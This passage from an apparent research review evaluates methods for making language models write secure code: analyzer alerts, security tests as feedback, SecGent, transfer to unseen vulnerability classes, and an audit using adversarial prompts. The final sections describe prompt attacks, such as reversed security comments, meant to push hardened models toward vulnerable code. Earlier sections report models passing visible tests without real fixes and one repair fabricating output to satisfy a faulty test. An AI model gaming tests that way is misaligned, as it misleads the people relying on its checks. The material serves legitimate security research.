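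### How much an alert reveals

Guidance can repair only what the analyzer detects. Lunghi and colleagues therefore compared the alerts from Semgrep and Bandit with each benchmark's own security verdicts on working programs. These are the results for DeepSeek's programs:

| Benchmark | Working programs that are vulnerable | Vulnerable programs that are flagged (recall) | Flagged programs that are vulnerable (precision) |
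|---|---|---|---|
| SecEvalPlus | 62.0% | 4.2% | 75.0% |
| RiskyPy | 45.5% | 93.8% | 47.6% |
| BaxBench | 41.0% | 32.4% | 38.6% |

On SecEvalPlus, recall was between 4.2% and 5.6% for the three models. Even if a model repaired every flagged program perfectly, more than 94% of the vulnerable programs would remain vulnerable. This limits the methods to small gains, and none of the improvements on SecEvalPlus was significant.

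Recall is high on RiskyPy because its tasks were chosen to trigger the analyzers. But precision is barely above the base rate, since 47.6% of the flagged programs were vulnerable, against 45.5% of all working programs. An alert is therefore almost no evidence that a program is vulnerable. About half of the alerts on working programs are for code that the judge rated secure, which the model is then asked to change. On BaxBench, flagged programs were slightly less likely to be exploitable than the average program.

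The study's outcome depends on how security is measured. Lunghi and colleagues compared four analyzer-guided methods on three models with RiskyPy: Comment, Steering, FDSP and a version of FDSP that uses Semgrep. In all 12 comparisons, the share of programs that worked and had no alerts from the guiding analyzer rose significantly, by 12 to 48 points. By the independent judge's measure, the share of secure and correct programs rose significantly in only two of the 12, FDSP and Steering on DeepSeek.

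### Which repairs the models could make

The study used 225 Semgrep rules, but only 11 ever interrupted Steering. For each of those 11, Lunghi and colleagues compared the final program with the one the same model wrote without guidance. A case counts as solved if a working but vulnerable program became secure and still worked, and as broken if a working program stopped working. The table gives the numbers of solved, broken and total cases for the main rules. The figures for DeepSeek and the larger Qwen model combine three runs.

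| What Semgrep flags | Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | Qwen2.5-72B | DeepSeek-V4.1-flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python's standard XML parser | 0 solved, 2 broken of 33 | 9 solved, 6 broken of 99 | 30 solved, 2 broken of 99 |
| `eval`, which runs text as code | 0 solved, 6 broken of 19 | 2 solved, 23 broken of 63 | 21 solved, 0 broken of 33 |
| `pickle`, which can run code while loading data | 1 solved, 4 broken of 6 | 3 solved, 6 broken of 14 | 7 solved, 2 broken of 12 |
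| Commands passed through a shell | 0 solved, 5 broken of 18 | 1 solved, 3 broken of 48 | 4 solved, 5 broken of 45 |
| A server open to outside connections | 0 solved, 7 broken of 27 | 0 solved, 13 broken of 82 | 0 solved, 18 broken of 78 |

Most of the remaining cases had no effect, either because the alert persisted or because the original program was already secure.

Replacing the XML parser mostly means importing a safer library with the same functions. Removing `eval` from a calculator requires new code to interpret the expression. The Qwen models usually removed the call but failed to produce a working program. DeepSeek solved 21 of 33 such cases without breaking any. The larger Qwen model, with five times as many parameters as the smaller one, still broke far more programs than it repaired.

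The last row shows why results fell on BaxBench, where the tasks require a setting that Semgrep flags. In 83 cases, the rule interrupted a program whose unguided version had worked. In 79 of them, the models removed the setting, even though the prompt told them to ignore recommendations that conflict with the task. As a result, DeepSeek's secure-and-correct rate fell from 38.9% to 28.6%. The share of its servers that an exploit could breach also fell, from 32.1% to 22.2%, but removing the setting can make a server harder to attack simply by making it unreachable.

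The models didn't always remove the behaviour that an alert flagged. Another rule flags requests to web addresses that the program receives while running. Many RiskyPy tasks require such requests, and DeepSeek kept the flagged behaviour in 53.4% of those cases. Because the models ignore wrong alerts only some of the time, Lunghi and colleagues recommend filtering out alerts that conflict with the specification before they reach the model. They also suggest letting a model keep flagged code if it can justify the code from the specification, but they haven't tested this.

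### Security tests in the prompt and as feedback

A failed security test is stronger evidence than an analyzer alert. Tests can help a model if it reads them before writing the program, or if it receives the failures afterwards and makes repairs. *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, August 2026) separated these two effects in 2,705 runs. The runs used 31 Python tasks, covering 16 vulnerability classes, from CWEval, CodeGuard+ and a third benchmark, SALLM. The models were four Qwen models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

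Each task has visible tests, which the model may see, and hidden tests, which are used only to determine the final result. The two sets use different kinds of attack or input, so a model can't pass the hidden tests just by blocking the exact inputs it has seen. For example, a visible test might use a web address disguised one way, and a hidden test might use one disguised another way.

Showing the model all visible tests in advance raised the secure-and-correct rate on the hidden tests by an average of 19.3 percentage points. It helped in seven of the nine combinations of model and benchmark. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model improved most, from 22.2% to 73.3% on CWEval, but DeepSeek's rate on CodeGuard+ fell from 89.1% to 81.8%. On SALLM, the smallest Qwen model wrote more working code after seeing the tests, but the share of its programs that passed the security tests fell from 74.5%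 to 56.4%.

The team measured repair by giving the model test failures from programs it had written from the task description alone. Both feedback methods started from the same 465 programs, so differences in the first draft couldn't affect the comparison. Of these, 252 failed at least one visible test and went back to the model for up to two revisions. One method returned the full logs of all failures, and the other returned a short, structured description of at most two, with security failures first.

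| Feedback | Programs revised | Became secure and correct | Stopped being secure and correct | Stopped working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full logs | 252 | 83 | 3 | 15 |
| Structured | 252 | 80 | 0 | 8 |

Structured feedback repaired about a third of the programs it revised, and none that had been secure and correct got worse. Few programs got worse partly because the loop never revises one that passes the visible tests. The eight that stopped working had been vulnerable before revision. Structured feedback and full logs each did better on six programs and tied on the other 453, so the format of the feedback hardly mattered. Putting security first occasionally led to programs that were secure but incorrect. On one path traversal task, full logs produced a secure and correct program after one revision, while structured feedback produced a secure program that no longer deleted files in nested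 folders.

A model can also see the tests in advance and receive any failures afterwards. In that setting, only 47 of 330 programs needed revision, and 18 of those 47 became secure and correct.

Feedback stops when the visible tests pass, even if the program is still vulnerable:

| What the model received | Programs that passed every visible test | Of these, failed a hidden test |
|---|---|---|
| Task only | 213 | 12 (5.6%) |
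| Task and visible tests | 389 | 73 (18.8%) |
| Task, then structured feedback | 360 | 50 (13.9%) |

Both uses of tests produced many more good programs, but passing the visible tests became a less reliable sign that a program was good. A model that has seen the tests can write code that passes them without handling related attacks. On CodeGuard+, every program that DeepSeek wrote after seeing the tests passed them, so the feedback loop never started, yet 18.2% of those programs failed a hidden test. Including a wider range of attacks in the visible tests might have helped, but allowing more rounds of feedback would not have.

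The choice of tasks also affects the size of the gain. In a pilot, Liang and colleagues selected three CodeGuard+ tasks on which programs had failed or triggered feedback, and the gains were large. When they used all 11 suitable tasks, structured feedback repaired only 4 of 110 programs. They excluded the pilot from the main results, but the 2,705 runs still repeat just 31 tasks, and no difference between methods was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

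### SecGent: tests that the model writes itself

Liang and colleagues had security tests ready for every task, but a developer who asks for a new function usually has none. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (Al Mamun and Uddin, October 2026) presents SecGent, a method in which a model writes the tests as well as the program.

SecGent first looks for vulnerability classes that might apply to the task. Because task descriptions specify what a program should do and seldom mention weaknesses, a language model rewrites MITRE's 944 entries in programmers' vocabulary. For each task, the model also writes a hypothetical insecure solution, which serves as the query for searching the rewritten entries. The top five results included the class that the benchmark targets, or a direct subclass, for 89.1% of CWEval's tasks, compared with only 47.1% when the task description was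 used to search the original entries.

A testing model then reads the task and the five entries and writes one functional test and one security test. No program exists yet, so it can't adapt the tests to a particular solution. Next, a coding model writes the program from the task and the same five entries, without seeing the tests. If a test fails, the coding model gets the error and proposes a repair, up to twice.

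SecGent accepts a repair only if it improves one test result and worsens neither. If f and s are 1 when a program passes the functional and security test and 0 when it fails, a repair y′ replaces the current program y when

f(y′) ≥ f(y) and s(y′) ≥ s(y), with at least one of them strictly greater

A repair that blocks an attack by breaking the tested function is therefore rejected.

### What retrieved security advice costs in working code

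Al Mamun and Uddin compared SecGent with two simpler ways of giving a model security advice, plain retrieval and CodeGuarder. Plain retrieval adds an instruction to write secure code and the five MITRE descriptions that best match the task description. CodeGuarder adds explanations of vulnerabilities and examples of vulnerable and repaired code. They also tested AutoGen, in which one copy of the model reviews another's program without security advice. The table gives the secure-and-correct rate on all 119 CWEval tasks, with pass@1 in brackets, both in percent.

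| Model | Task only | Plain retrieval | CodeGuarder | AutoGen | SecGent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 49.9 (70.9) | 67.6 (71.3) | 53.1 (61.0) | 64.2 (78.0) | 77.1 (80.2) |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 53.6 (74.1) | 70.1 (73.9) | 59.3 (63.2) | 62.5 (83.9) | 79.7 (85.7) |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 48.6 (70.4) | 52.9 (67.4) | 43.0 (54.3) | 53.3 (76.0) | 63.2 (75.5) |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 54.6 (76.5) | 57.1 (65.4) | 52.1 (62.0) | 56.5 (78.7) | 66.2 (77.0) |
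| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 81.2 (84.7) | 86.6 (89.6) | 69.6 (72.8) | 87.9 (89.9) | 92.1 (92.8) |

CodeGuarder lowered pass@1 on every model, by an average of 12.9 points on the four open-weight ones. This loss cancelled its security gain on those four, so their average secure-and-correct rate stayed at about 52%. On Claude Sonnet 5.5, the secure-and-correct rate fell by 11.6 points.

Plain retrieval lowered the open-weight models' pass@1 by an average of 3.5 points, with most of the loss coming from Qwen3-Coder-30B. Advice can break code by making the model's checks too strict. For example, one task stores values in a web response header, where an attacker could add a line break to insert headers of their own. With plain retrieval, Qwen3-Coder-30B blocked the line breaks but also required the language setting to be a single code such as `en-US`, so four of its five programs rejected ordinary lists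 of languages and failed the functional test. SecGent's version rejected only the line breaks.

Irrelevant advice can be worse than none. When SecGent retrieved entries on path traversal for a JavaScript task about unsafe deserialization, only 4 of 20 programs worked, compared with 15 of 20 without advice. This doesn't prove that the entries caused the drop, but a defence against the wrong attack can easily interfere with the task.

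SecGent had the highest secure-and-correct rate on all five models. On the open-weight models, it averaged 71.6%, compared with 61.9% for plain retrieval. Al Mamun and Uddin describe this 9.7-point lead as 15.5%, which is the relative increase.

### What the repairs contributed

Most of SecGent's gain came before any test ran. On the open-weight models, it raised the average rate by about 20 points over prompting with the task alone, and returning test failures to the model accounted for a little under two of those points. Gemma benefited most from the test feedback, with its rate rising from 72.3% to 77.1%.

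Across five models, SecGent accepted 291 repairs. CWEval's tests, which SecGent had no access to, showed that 71 of the repaired programs became both secure and correct, while 11 stopped being both. Of the 71, 66 hadn't worked before the repair. The feedback therefore mostly fixed programs that didn't work, often ones that had failed to compile, and seldom fixed a vulnerability in code that already worked.

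The 11 losses show that the acceptance rule protects only what the generated tests check. In one case, the task was to return the output of `ls -l`, which lists a folder's contents. The model's first program was secure and correct, but a generated test wrongly required the output to include the folder's own name, so the repaired program added a made-up entry with that name. The new version passed both generated tests but failed CWEval's functional test. Other faulty tests rewarded unsafe behaviour or, as in the header task, didn't include enough ordinary input.

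Al Mamun and Uddin also compared SecGent with Claude Code, a coding agent that can run and check its own programs. Both systems used Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 48 of the CWEval tasks, with five attempts at each task.

| Method | Secure-and-correct rate | pass@1 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, asked for working code | 86.7% | 94.2% |
| Claude Code, asked for working and secure code | 87.9% | 88.8% |
| SecGent | 93.3% | 93.3% |

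Asking Claude Code for security lowered its pass@1 by 5.4 points and raised its secure-and-correct rate by only 1.2 points. When asked only for working code, it produced no secure and correct program in five attempts at each of six tasks, although it could run any checks. SecGent's lead over Claude Code with the better of the two prompts is about 13 of 240 programs. Part of that lead may come from the list of likely vulnerabilities, which Claude Code didn't receive.

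## Tests on vulnerability classes absent from training

SecGent can look up nearly any class of vulnerability because its search covers all 944 of MITRE's entries. Trained methods learn from examples of far fewer classes, nine for SVEN and 25 for SafeCoder. Whether their gains extend to other classes depends on whether the model learned only particular repairs, such as putting a placeholder in a database query, or something more general about how attackers abuse programs.

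### What "unseen" can mean

In most of these tests, a class counts as unseen if its CWE number does not occur in the training data. This is a weak condition when the training data includes closely related classes. He and Vechev held out CWE-119, a broad class for memory buffer errors, when they tested SVEN. MITRE lists out-of-bounds reads (CWE-125) and out-of-bounds writes (CWE-787) directly under it, and SVEN had trained on both. One of the held-out prompts asks for code that indexes a fixed array. The right answer is a bounds check, which SVEN had already learned from the other two classes.

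A stricter test holds out a whole family of flaws from training. Because related classes are hard to separate cleanly, Wang and colleagues sorted them by hand for SecPI into an injection group and a memory-safety group, then trained on one and tested on the other. Even these groups overlap somewhat. The injection group includes CWE-20 (improper input validation), which is broad enough to cover an unchecked array index. It also includes CWE-676 (use of dangerous functions); a standard example is `strcpy`, a C function that copies text without checking whether it fits.

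In the strictest sense, a vulnerability class is absent from training only if it is also absent from the base model's original training data. Code models are trained on much of the world's public code, along with documentation and discussion of common flaws, so a class missing from a few thousand security examples is rarely new to the model. A strict test would need a flaw discovered after the model was trained or one specific to a private library, and none of the results below come from such a test.

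The table compares the main results, including those for tree-like self-play, a training method from *Learn from Your Mistakes* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Arrows run from the result without each method to the result with it. SafeCoder's figures are averages over four models, and SecureVibe's are for the better of its two kinds of further training.

| Method | Held out | Measure | Result | Counts working code? |
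|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVEN | 4 classes, 12 prompts | Security rate | 53.4% → 77.1% | No |
| SVEN | 13 classes, 17 prompts | Security rate | 49.1% → 57.3% | No |
| SafeCoder | 10 classes, 15 prompts | Security rate | 57.9% → 59.5% | No |
| Tree-like self-play, CodeLlama-7B | 40 classes, 150 samples | Flaws found | 64 → 34 | No |
| Tree-like self-play, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | The same | Flaws found | 30 → 26 | No |
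| SecPI, trained on injection | Memory-safety tasks in CWEval | Secure-and-correct rate | +8.9 points | Yes |
| SecPI, trained on memory safety | Injection tasks in CWEval | Secure-and-correct rate | +24.8 points | Yes |
| SecureVibe | 48 classes, 78 SusVibes tasks | Secure-and-correct rate | 7.7% → 19.2% | Yes |
| SecureVibe | 3 classes, 140 BaxBench tasks | Secure-and-correct rate | 10.7% → 17.9% | Yes |

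### SVEN and SafeCoder: some fixes carry over

SVEN's gain shrinks as tests differ more from its training data. On the nine trained classes, the secure prefix raised CodeGen-2.7B's security rate by 33 points. It added 24 points on the four held-out classes from the 2021 Copilot study and only 8 on the other thirteen. Results also varied widely between prompts. He and Vechev found clear improvements on 6 of the 12 prompts for the Copilot study classes and 5 of the 17 for the other thirteen, with little change on most of the rest. On one task, saving a file with restricted access, the security rate fell by 19.9 points.

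Their examples show how a fix can carry over. One held-out class is unsafe deserialization, and its prompts ask for code that loads data in the YAML format from a web request:

```python
data = yaml.load(payload)        # an attacker's data may run code
data = yaml.safe_load(payload)   # plain data only
```

The prefix made `safe_load` more likely, although no function in SVEN's training set calls it. He and Vechev think the likely reason is that the set contains other functions whose names begin with `safe_`. If so, the model learned to prefer names that start with "safe", and the result is only weak evidence that it learned about deserialization. That preference would not help where the safe function has an unrelated name.

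In a second example, which concerns hard-coded passwords, the model was asked to write code that checks whether a user is a moderator. The unmodified model often wrote the password "admin" into the code. With the prefix, it was more likely to read passwords from a file, such as `/home/pi/mod.yaml`, which it had apparently invented. This code counts as secure because it has no hard-coded password, but it works only if the file exists. He and Vechev's held-out results include no tests of whether the code works. Fu and colleagues did measure this when they re-tested SVEN, and they also found it weaker on classes outside its training.

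SafeCoder's result looks much weaker than SVEN's, but its test was harder. *Instruction Tuning for Secure Code Generation* reuses SVEN's 29 held-out prompts and drops the 14 whose classes SafeCoder had since trained on. SVEN had clearly improved 7 of those 14, but only 4 of the 15 that remained. On these 15, SafeCoder changed the security rate as follows, compared with ordinary instruction tuning:

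| Model | Ordinary tuning | SafeCoder | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 57.7% | 67.4% | +9.7 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 49.3% | 50.4% | +1.1 |
| Phi-2-2.7B | 63.3% | 62.8% | −0.5 |
| StarCoder-1B | 61.4% | 57.4% | −4.0 |

The four models gained an average of 1.6 points on vulnerability classes absent from training, compared with 25 points on the trained classes. Mistral's improvement is the exception, but it could come from two or three of the 15 prompts.

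Training on a vulnerability class in one programming language may not carry over to another. The SafeCoder team also trained StarCoder-1B only on SVEN's pairs, which are in Python, C and C++, and tested it in other languages. The next table gives the model's security rate on tasks from three classes that those pairs cover.

| Task | Ordinary tuning | SVEN's pairs only | All of SafeCoder's data |
|---|---|---|---|
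| Path traversal, JavaScript | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Path traversal, Ruby | 0% | 0% | 99% |
| Path traversal, Java | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Command injection, JavaScript | 0% | 5% | 100% |
| Command injection, Ruby | 0% | 96% | 100% |
| Cross-site scripting, JavaScript | 0% | 1% | 100% |
| Cross-site scripting, Go | 0% | 58% | 100% |

Examples of path traversal in other languages fixed the JavaScript task completely but did not improve results on the Ruby or Java tasks. A model that had learned that a filename can point outside its folder should have improved on all three. The results are consistent with a small model that has learned particular repairs, some of which happen to look similar in another language.

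Two other methods reportedly succeeded on held-out classes, but their tests were less informative. Huang and colleagues tested DeepGuard on SVEN's four classes and 12 prompts, and found that it stayed strong on all five models while SVEN dropped on some. They plotted only secure@1_pass, which doesn't show whether the models wrote less working code. Nazzal and colleagues withheld some classes when training PromSec's graph network. However, Bandit still had rules for those classes, and its results still determined which programs needed another round, so the method as a whole could detect flaws that were absent from the network's training.

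### Tree-like self-play: were the test classes really absent?

Tree-like self-play starts from 1,353 secure C and C++ functions out of DiverseVul, a collection of real vulnerability fixes. A language model marks the points in each function where a programmer could have gone wrong, such as the place just before a call to `strncpy`, which limits how much text it copies. The model in training then continues the function from that point in its own way, perhaps with the unsafe `strcpy`. Training teaches it to prefer the original function y to its own version y′:

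L = log(1 + exp(−(f(y) − f(y′))))

f(y) = λ · log( P_new(y) / P_old(y) )

P_old is the model at the start of the round, P_new is the model being trained, and λ sets the scale. The original and the alternative both start with f = 0, so L starts at log 2 ≈ 0.69. With λ = 1, if training doubles the probability of the original and halves that of the alternative, L falls to 0.22. The new model then writes the alternatives for the next round. The published algorithm does not check that an alternative is insecure, so the model may also learn to avoid safe code just because it differs from the original.

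Chen and colleagues say in their set-up that they train on 110 vulnerability classes and test on 40 "previously unseen" ones. In their results, they describe the 40 as all the classes in CodeQL's standard benchmark, which they call widely recognized as critical. Those are the classes one would most expect to find in the training data. A clean split was possible, because DiverseVul has 150 classes and the researchers could have set aside the 40 that CodeQL covers, but neither description establishes that they did. Even with a clean split, most of the 40 test classes are probably closely related to a class in the training data.

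The gain also varies by model. The number of flaws fell by almost half on CodeLlama-7B but by about an eighth on the two Qwen models, from 30 to 26 and from 37 to 32. For the smaller Qwen model, the number of flawed files fell only from 29 to 27. The three reductions in flaws average about 25%, which is close to the 24.5% in the paper's abstract but below the 32% in its introduction.

A language model counted these flaws, and no tests checked whether the programs worked. This makes it hard to interpret the result for ordinary fine-tuning, which Chen and colleagues ran as a comparison. Fine-tuning almost doubled the number of flaws on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, from 30 to 58, but raised pass@1 on HumanEval from 51.6% to 73.3%. They attribute the extra flaws to overfitting. Another possible explanation is that the unmodified model often gave incomplete answers, which left the judge less code in which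 to find flaws. Tree-like self-play raised pass@1 only to 55.0%, so part of its advantage over fine-tuning could also come from writing less finished code.

### SecPI: from one family of flaws to another

SecPI's cross-family test is the most demanding of these, and it measures correctness as well as security. Wang and colleagues trained QwQ 32B only on problems whose vulnerability classes all belonged to one group, either injection or memory safety, then tested it on CWEval tasks from the other group. Training on injection raised the share of programs that were both secure and correct by 8.9 points on memory-safety tasks (the abstract gives 9.9), and training on memory safety raised it by 24.8 points on injection tasks. Among working programs, the share that were secure rose by 26.0 and 39.3 points, respectively.

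All of SecPI's training problems are in Python, where the classic memory errors of C rarely occur. Its memory-safety problems are therefore more likely to involve errors such as allocating too much memory, one of the most common classes in the data. Training on memory limits in Python is unlikely to teach a model how to fix SQL injection, so shared fixes are a poor explanation for this gain.

Steering also leaves fewer programs that work, though the size of the drop is uncertain. The published table lists secure-and-correct rates higher than the secure share of working programs, which is impossible, so the values in the two rows seem to be swapped. Swapping them back implies that pass@1 fell from about 90% to 70% on the memory-safety tasks and from 88% to 77% on the injection tasks. On memory safety, that would mean 9 more secure and correct programs per hundred and about 20 more that don't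 work.

The training text may also have mentioned the held-out family. Wang and colleagues split the data by the classes attached to each problem, but the training text is DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, which lists classes that might apply to a task and then dismisses some of them. A model trained only on injection problems could still have been trained on sentences about buffer overflows, though this would not undermine the practical result.

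### SecureVibe: 48 new class numbers

Among evaluations with real tests of both security and function, SecureVibe's covers the most unseen classes. Wang and colleagues counted a class as unseen if its exact class number was absent from both training sets. In SusVibes, where an agent adds features to existing Python projects, 78 tasks involve 48 unseen classes, and seven of those tasks also involve a class from training.

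| Training | SusVibes: working | SusVibes: secure and correct | BaxBench: working | BaxBench: secure and correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.5% | 7.7% | 31.4% | 10.7% |
| Fine-tuning | 30.8% | 12.8% | 33.6% | 13.6% |
| Then reinforcement learning | 33.3% | 15.4% | 39.3% | 17.9% |
| Then hints | 38.5% | 19.2% | 40.0% | 13.6% |

With hints, the secure-and-correct rate on SusVibes more than doubled, a statistically significant gain. Counted in whole tasks, the agent's working solutions rose from 16 to 30, and the number of those that were secure rose from 6 to 15. The secure share of working solutions rose from 37.5% to 50%. If that share had not changed, the extra working solutions would still have accounted for about five of the nine additional secure ones. More than half of the apparent transfer of security skill could therefore be an improvement in programming.

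On BaxBench, hints raised the number of working servers but left the secure share at 34%. Reinforcement learning raised that share to 45%. Only three of the benchmark's vulnerability classes were absent from training, and Wang and colleagues call one of them, CWE-434 (upload of dangerous files), similar to path traversal, which was in training. They use this similarity to explain why hints did better than reinforcement learning on file uploads, since the hints for path traversal were especially detailed and mentioned filenames and extensions.

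### What explains the transfer

Most of the gains SVEN and SafeCoder made outside their training classes came from fixes that those classes share with the training classes. This explains why SVEN improved array indexing and YAML loading but not most of the thirteen further classes, and why gains on path traversal carried over to JavaScript but not to Ruby. Chen and colleagues report a related limit for tree-like self-play. It does well on flaws where the mistake and its effect are close together in the program, such as a missing escape in a web page, but worse where they are far apart, as when code uses memory that an earlier step has freed. Methods that train on a few marked tokens seem to transfer when the fix is a few similar tokens.

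SecPI suggests a different mechanism, a general habit of checking for security problems. In the experiment with harmless exercises and the same security prompt, the secure share of QwQ's working programs on CWEval rose by 25.9 points, compared with 30.0 for security-relevant exercises. Most of the 30.0-point gain therefore did not depend on seeing exercises prone to vulnerabilities, let alone ones from the class being tested. Security-relevant exercises mattered more for keeping the code correct, since the secure-and-correct rate rose only about half as much without them.

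A habit of looking for flaws helps only a model that can recognize them, and good evidence suggests that QwQ already could. A detailed security prompt raised its secure-and-correct rate almost as much as training did. Training produced a gain of nearly 10 points with about 440 examples, far too few to teach dozens of vulnerability classes from scratch. Before training, QwQ's reasoning on CWEval mentioned the relevant class 14.5% of the time, judged by keywords. This rose to 39.5% with the detailed prompt, and to 51.8% after training with no prompt. SecPI also improved all four of its models on the CWEval tasks in languages other than Python, by 4.5 to 14.0 points, whereas StarCoder-1B had often failed to transfer a repair from one language to another. The models differ in size, age and training method, so the comparison can't isolate the cause, but a larger model has more knowledge for a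 new habit to draw on.

The most plausible explanation for the recent results is that training makes the model use security knowledge it already has. For common flaws, this is nearly as useful to a developer as teaching the model something new. But this explanation gives no reason to expect protection against a flaw the model has never read about, and the evidence for transfer between whole families of flaws comes from one model on one benchmark.

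### What "unseen" means for a knowledge base

Retrieval methods such as RESCUE and SEEK can supply knowledge the model lacks by searching a knowledge base for security advice related to the task and adding it to the prompt. The model's weights don't change, so a class counts as unseen when the knowledge base has no entry for it. RESCUE's average gain on unseen classes was 3.9 points. Such a gain must come either from advice about other classes or from knowledge the model already has and applies once the prompt mentions security. For example, an entry on checking filenames for path traversal can also help with file uploads.

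The limit is easier to remove with an index than in a trained model, because a developer can add an entry for a new flaw without training. When the index is as complete as SecGent's, the difficulty is finding the right entry. The search found neither the right class nor a direct subclass for about one in nine CWEval tasks.

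## Tests under adversarial prompts

In 2023, He and Vechev tested whether SVEN still improves security when the prompt changes, but they used only one task, unsubscribing an email address from a database without allowing SQL injection. They took the prompt variations from the 2021 Copilot study, which, as *Benchmarking Prompt Engineering Techniques for Secure Code Generation with GPT Models* (2025) points out, varied the prompt for only one of its 89 scenarios. The variations changed the comments, the surrounding code, or details such as the file's metadata. The security rate of the unmodified CodeGen-2.7B varied across these prompts. With SVEN's secure prefix it was 100% every time, and with the vulnerable prefix it never exceeded 1.6%.

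He and Vechev think the prefix gives the model a stronger signal than the prompt's wording. That is plausible, but the task was about as favorable to SVEN as possible. SQL injection is the largest class in its training data, and nobody designed the prompt variations to defeat it. The test also didn't measure whether the programs worked. In Fu and colleagues' later re-test, SVEN's largest loss of code that was both secure and correct came on a version of this task. The steady 100% may therefore include many programs that fail to unsubscribe the user.

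*SecCoder* also tests robustness, but by attacking the model instead of the prompt. It attaches SVEN's vulnerable prefix to CodeGen-2.7B and then adds a retrieved example of secure code to the prompt. The example raised the security rate from 37.2% to 42.7%, still far below the 59.1% that He and Vechev measured for the model with no prefix.

### The 2026 audit: results on the original measures

The broadest test of prompt changes so far is a January 2026 audit of SVEN, SafeCoder and PromSec, *How Secure is Secure Code Generation?* Its attacker can send prompts to a hardened model but cannot see or change the weights. GPT-4o wrote the altered prompts, which fall into four main kinds:

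- informal rephrasing, which makes the task sound like a beginner's question
- reversed security comments, which advise against a protection instead of recommending it
- sparse context, which leaves only one comment, sometimes turned into a short question
- dead code, which adds lines that have no effect on the program (PromSec only)

In the first phase, the team measured security much as each method's developers had. The table gives the security rates, with SVEN applied to CodeGen-2.7B and SafeCoder to CodeLlama-7B.

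| Change to the prompt | SVEN | SafeCoder | PromSec |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.7% | 89.0% | 88% |
| Reversed security comments | 80.6% | 80.6% | 95% |
| Informal rephrasing | about 85% | 86.3% | 90% |
| Sparse context | about 92% (question) | 86.4–86.8% | – |
| Dead code | – | – | 91–98% |

Reversed comments lowered the scores of the two trained methods the most, by 13 points for SVEN and 8 for SafeCoder. Each of the other changes lowered SafeCoder's score by less than three points.

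Comments that advise against security raised the security rate of the model with SVEN's vulnerable prefix from 35.2% to 46.3%. Both the secure and vulnerable versions moved toward the rate of the model without a prefix, whereas both would have become less secure if the model were simply obeying the comments. Adding the comments seems to weaken the prefix's control in either direction, which helps to explain the secure version's loss. This fits the earlier observation that a prefix has to share the model's attention with the prompt.

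PromSec's code scored as more secure under every adversarial change, including comments that named insecure practices. The auditors suggest that this is because harder inputs trigger more rounds of repair. But PromSec keeps revising code until Bandit raises no alerts, and Bandit also produced these scores, so the result mostly shows that PromSec can still produce code that passes Bandit. The auditors ran no functional tests on the attacked programs in this phase. The HumanEval scores they list for SVEN are identical to those in the original SVEN paper and come from unaltered prompts.

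### The same methods with unit tests

For the second phase, the team switched to Python tasks from CodeSecEval, whose unit tests check both function and security. SVEN and SafeCoder each had ten attempts at completing each of 67 programs, for an expected 670 programs per method. All figures in the next table are percentages of the expected programs.

| Method and prompt | Programs produced | Secure according to CodeQL | Secure and correct in unit tests | The audit's "consensus" |
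|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVEN, original | 79.4 | 66.3 | 5.8 | 7.0 |
| SVEN, reversed comments | 63.0 | 61.0 | 1.3 | 9.3 |
| SVEN, informal | 55.5 | 49.6 | 2.1 | 3.4 |
| SafeCoder, original | 73.4 | 64.8 | 3.0 | 10.2 |
| SafeCoder, reversed comments | 77.8 | 71.8 | 2.8 | 9.4 |
| SafeCoder, informal | 45.7 | 37.3 | 1.3 | 4.3 |
| PromSec, original | 100 | 98.5 | 13.3 | 15.5 |
| PromSec, reversed comments | 100 | 99.4 | 3.1 | 17.6 |
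| PromSec, informal | 100 | 99.6 | 4.8 | 15.2 |

PromSec shows the widest gap between CodeQL's results and the test results. Under adversarial prompts, more than 99% of its programs had no flaw that CodeQL could find, but fewer than 5% passed the tests. Most of the programs that failed the tests did not run. The share that failed to execute rose from 60.0% to 70.8% with reversed comments and to 76.0% with informal phrasing.

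In one of the audit's examples, a comment discouraged strong encryption. PromSec still generated a key of a safe length, but it wrote a script instead of the function named in the task, so the test had nothing to call. This failure to follow the specification would not help an attacker.

The audit's main claim is that static analyzers overestimate security by 7 to 21 times. This ratio divides CodeQL's security rate by the rate of programs that are both secure and correct, so it counts every broken program as a CodeQL error. CodeQL does miss many flaws, but it wasn't designed to detect missing functions.

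### Problems with the audit's numbers

The "consensus" column cannot match its description. According to the audit, a program counts toward it only if it passes CodeQL, Bandit, GPT-4o and the unit tests. The consensus rate therefore cannot exceed the unit-test rate, yet it does in all nine rows. For SVEN and SafeCoder, it is within 0.1 points of the share of programs that GPT-4o alone classified as secure, which suggests that the unit tests were left out of the calculation. The abstract's range of 3% to 17% comes from this column. The lower unit-test rates are the ones to use.

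Missing programs also distort the comparison, because the audit counts an empty answer against a model's security rate even though it contains no insecure code. With informal phrasing, SafeCoder's CodeQL rate drops from 64.8% to 37.3%, but among the programs it produced, the rate drops only from 88% to 82%. With reversed comments, SVEN's rate among the programs it produced rises from 84% to 97%. The audit is right to report missing programs, since developers lose something whenever one is missing, but the loss is one of usefulness rather than security.

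Even among only the programs SVEN produced, the unit-test pass rate fell from 7.3% to 2.1% with reversed comments, or from 39 programs to 9. Since each task has ten attempts, three tasks could account for all 30 lost programs. SafeCoder went from 20 programs to 19, a change too small to show an effect. The team gives no margins of error because repeated runs with the same random seed produced identical output, but a different seed might have given a different result.

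Some of the altered prompts also removed information that the tests require. In one task, the code must read a login token from a web request, and the original prompt names the header that holds it, `AuthToken`. The two attacked versions printed in the audit omit this name, but the test still uses it. SVEN's code looked for a header called `Authorization` and failed. A careful human programmer might have done the same. Even the original version is hard to pass, because the prompt requires the token to be loaded with `pickle`, while the test supplies it in JSON, a different format. One task proves little about the other 66, but it suggests a reason for such low rates that is unrelated to attacks or defences.

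The informal prompts weren't neutral paraphrases either, because GPT-4o was told to phrase them as a student would, in a way that would lead a model to write the particular vulnerability. A drop in security therefore doesn't show that casual language confuses a hardened model, since the request itself also changed.

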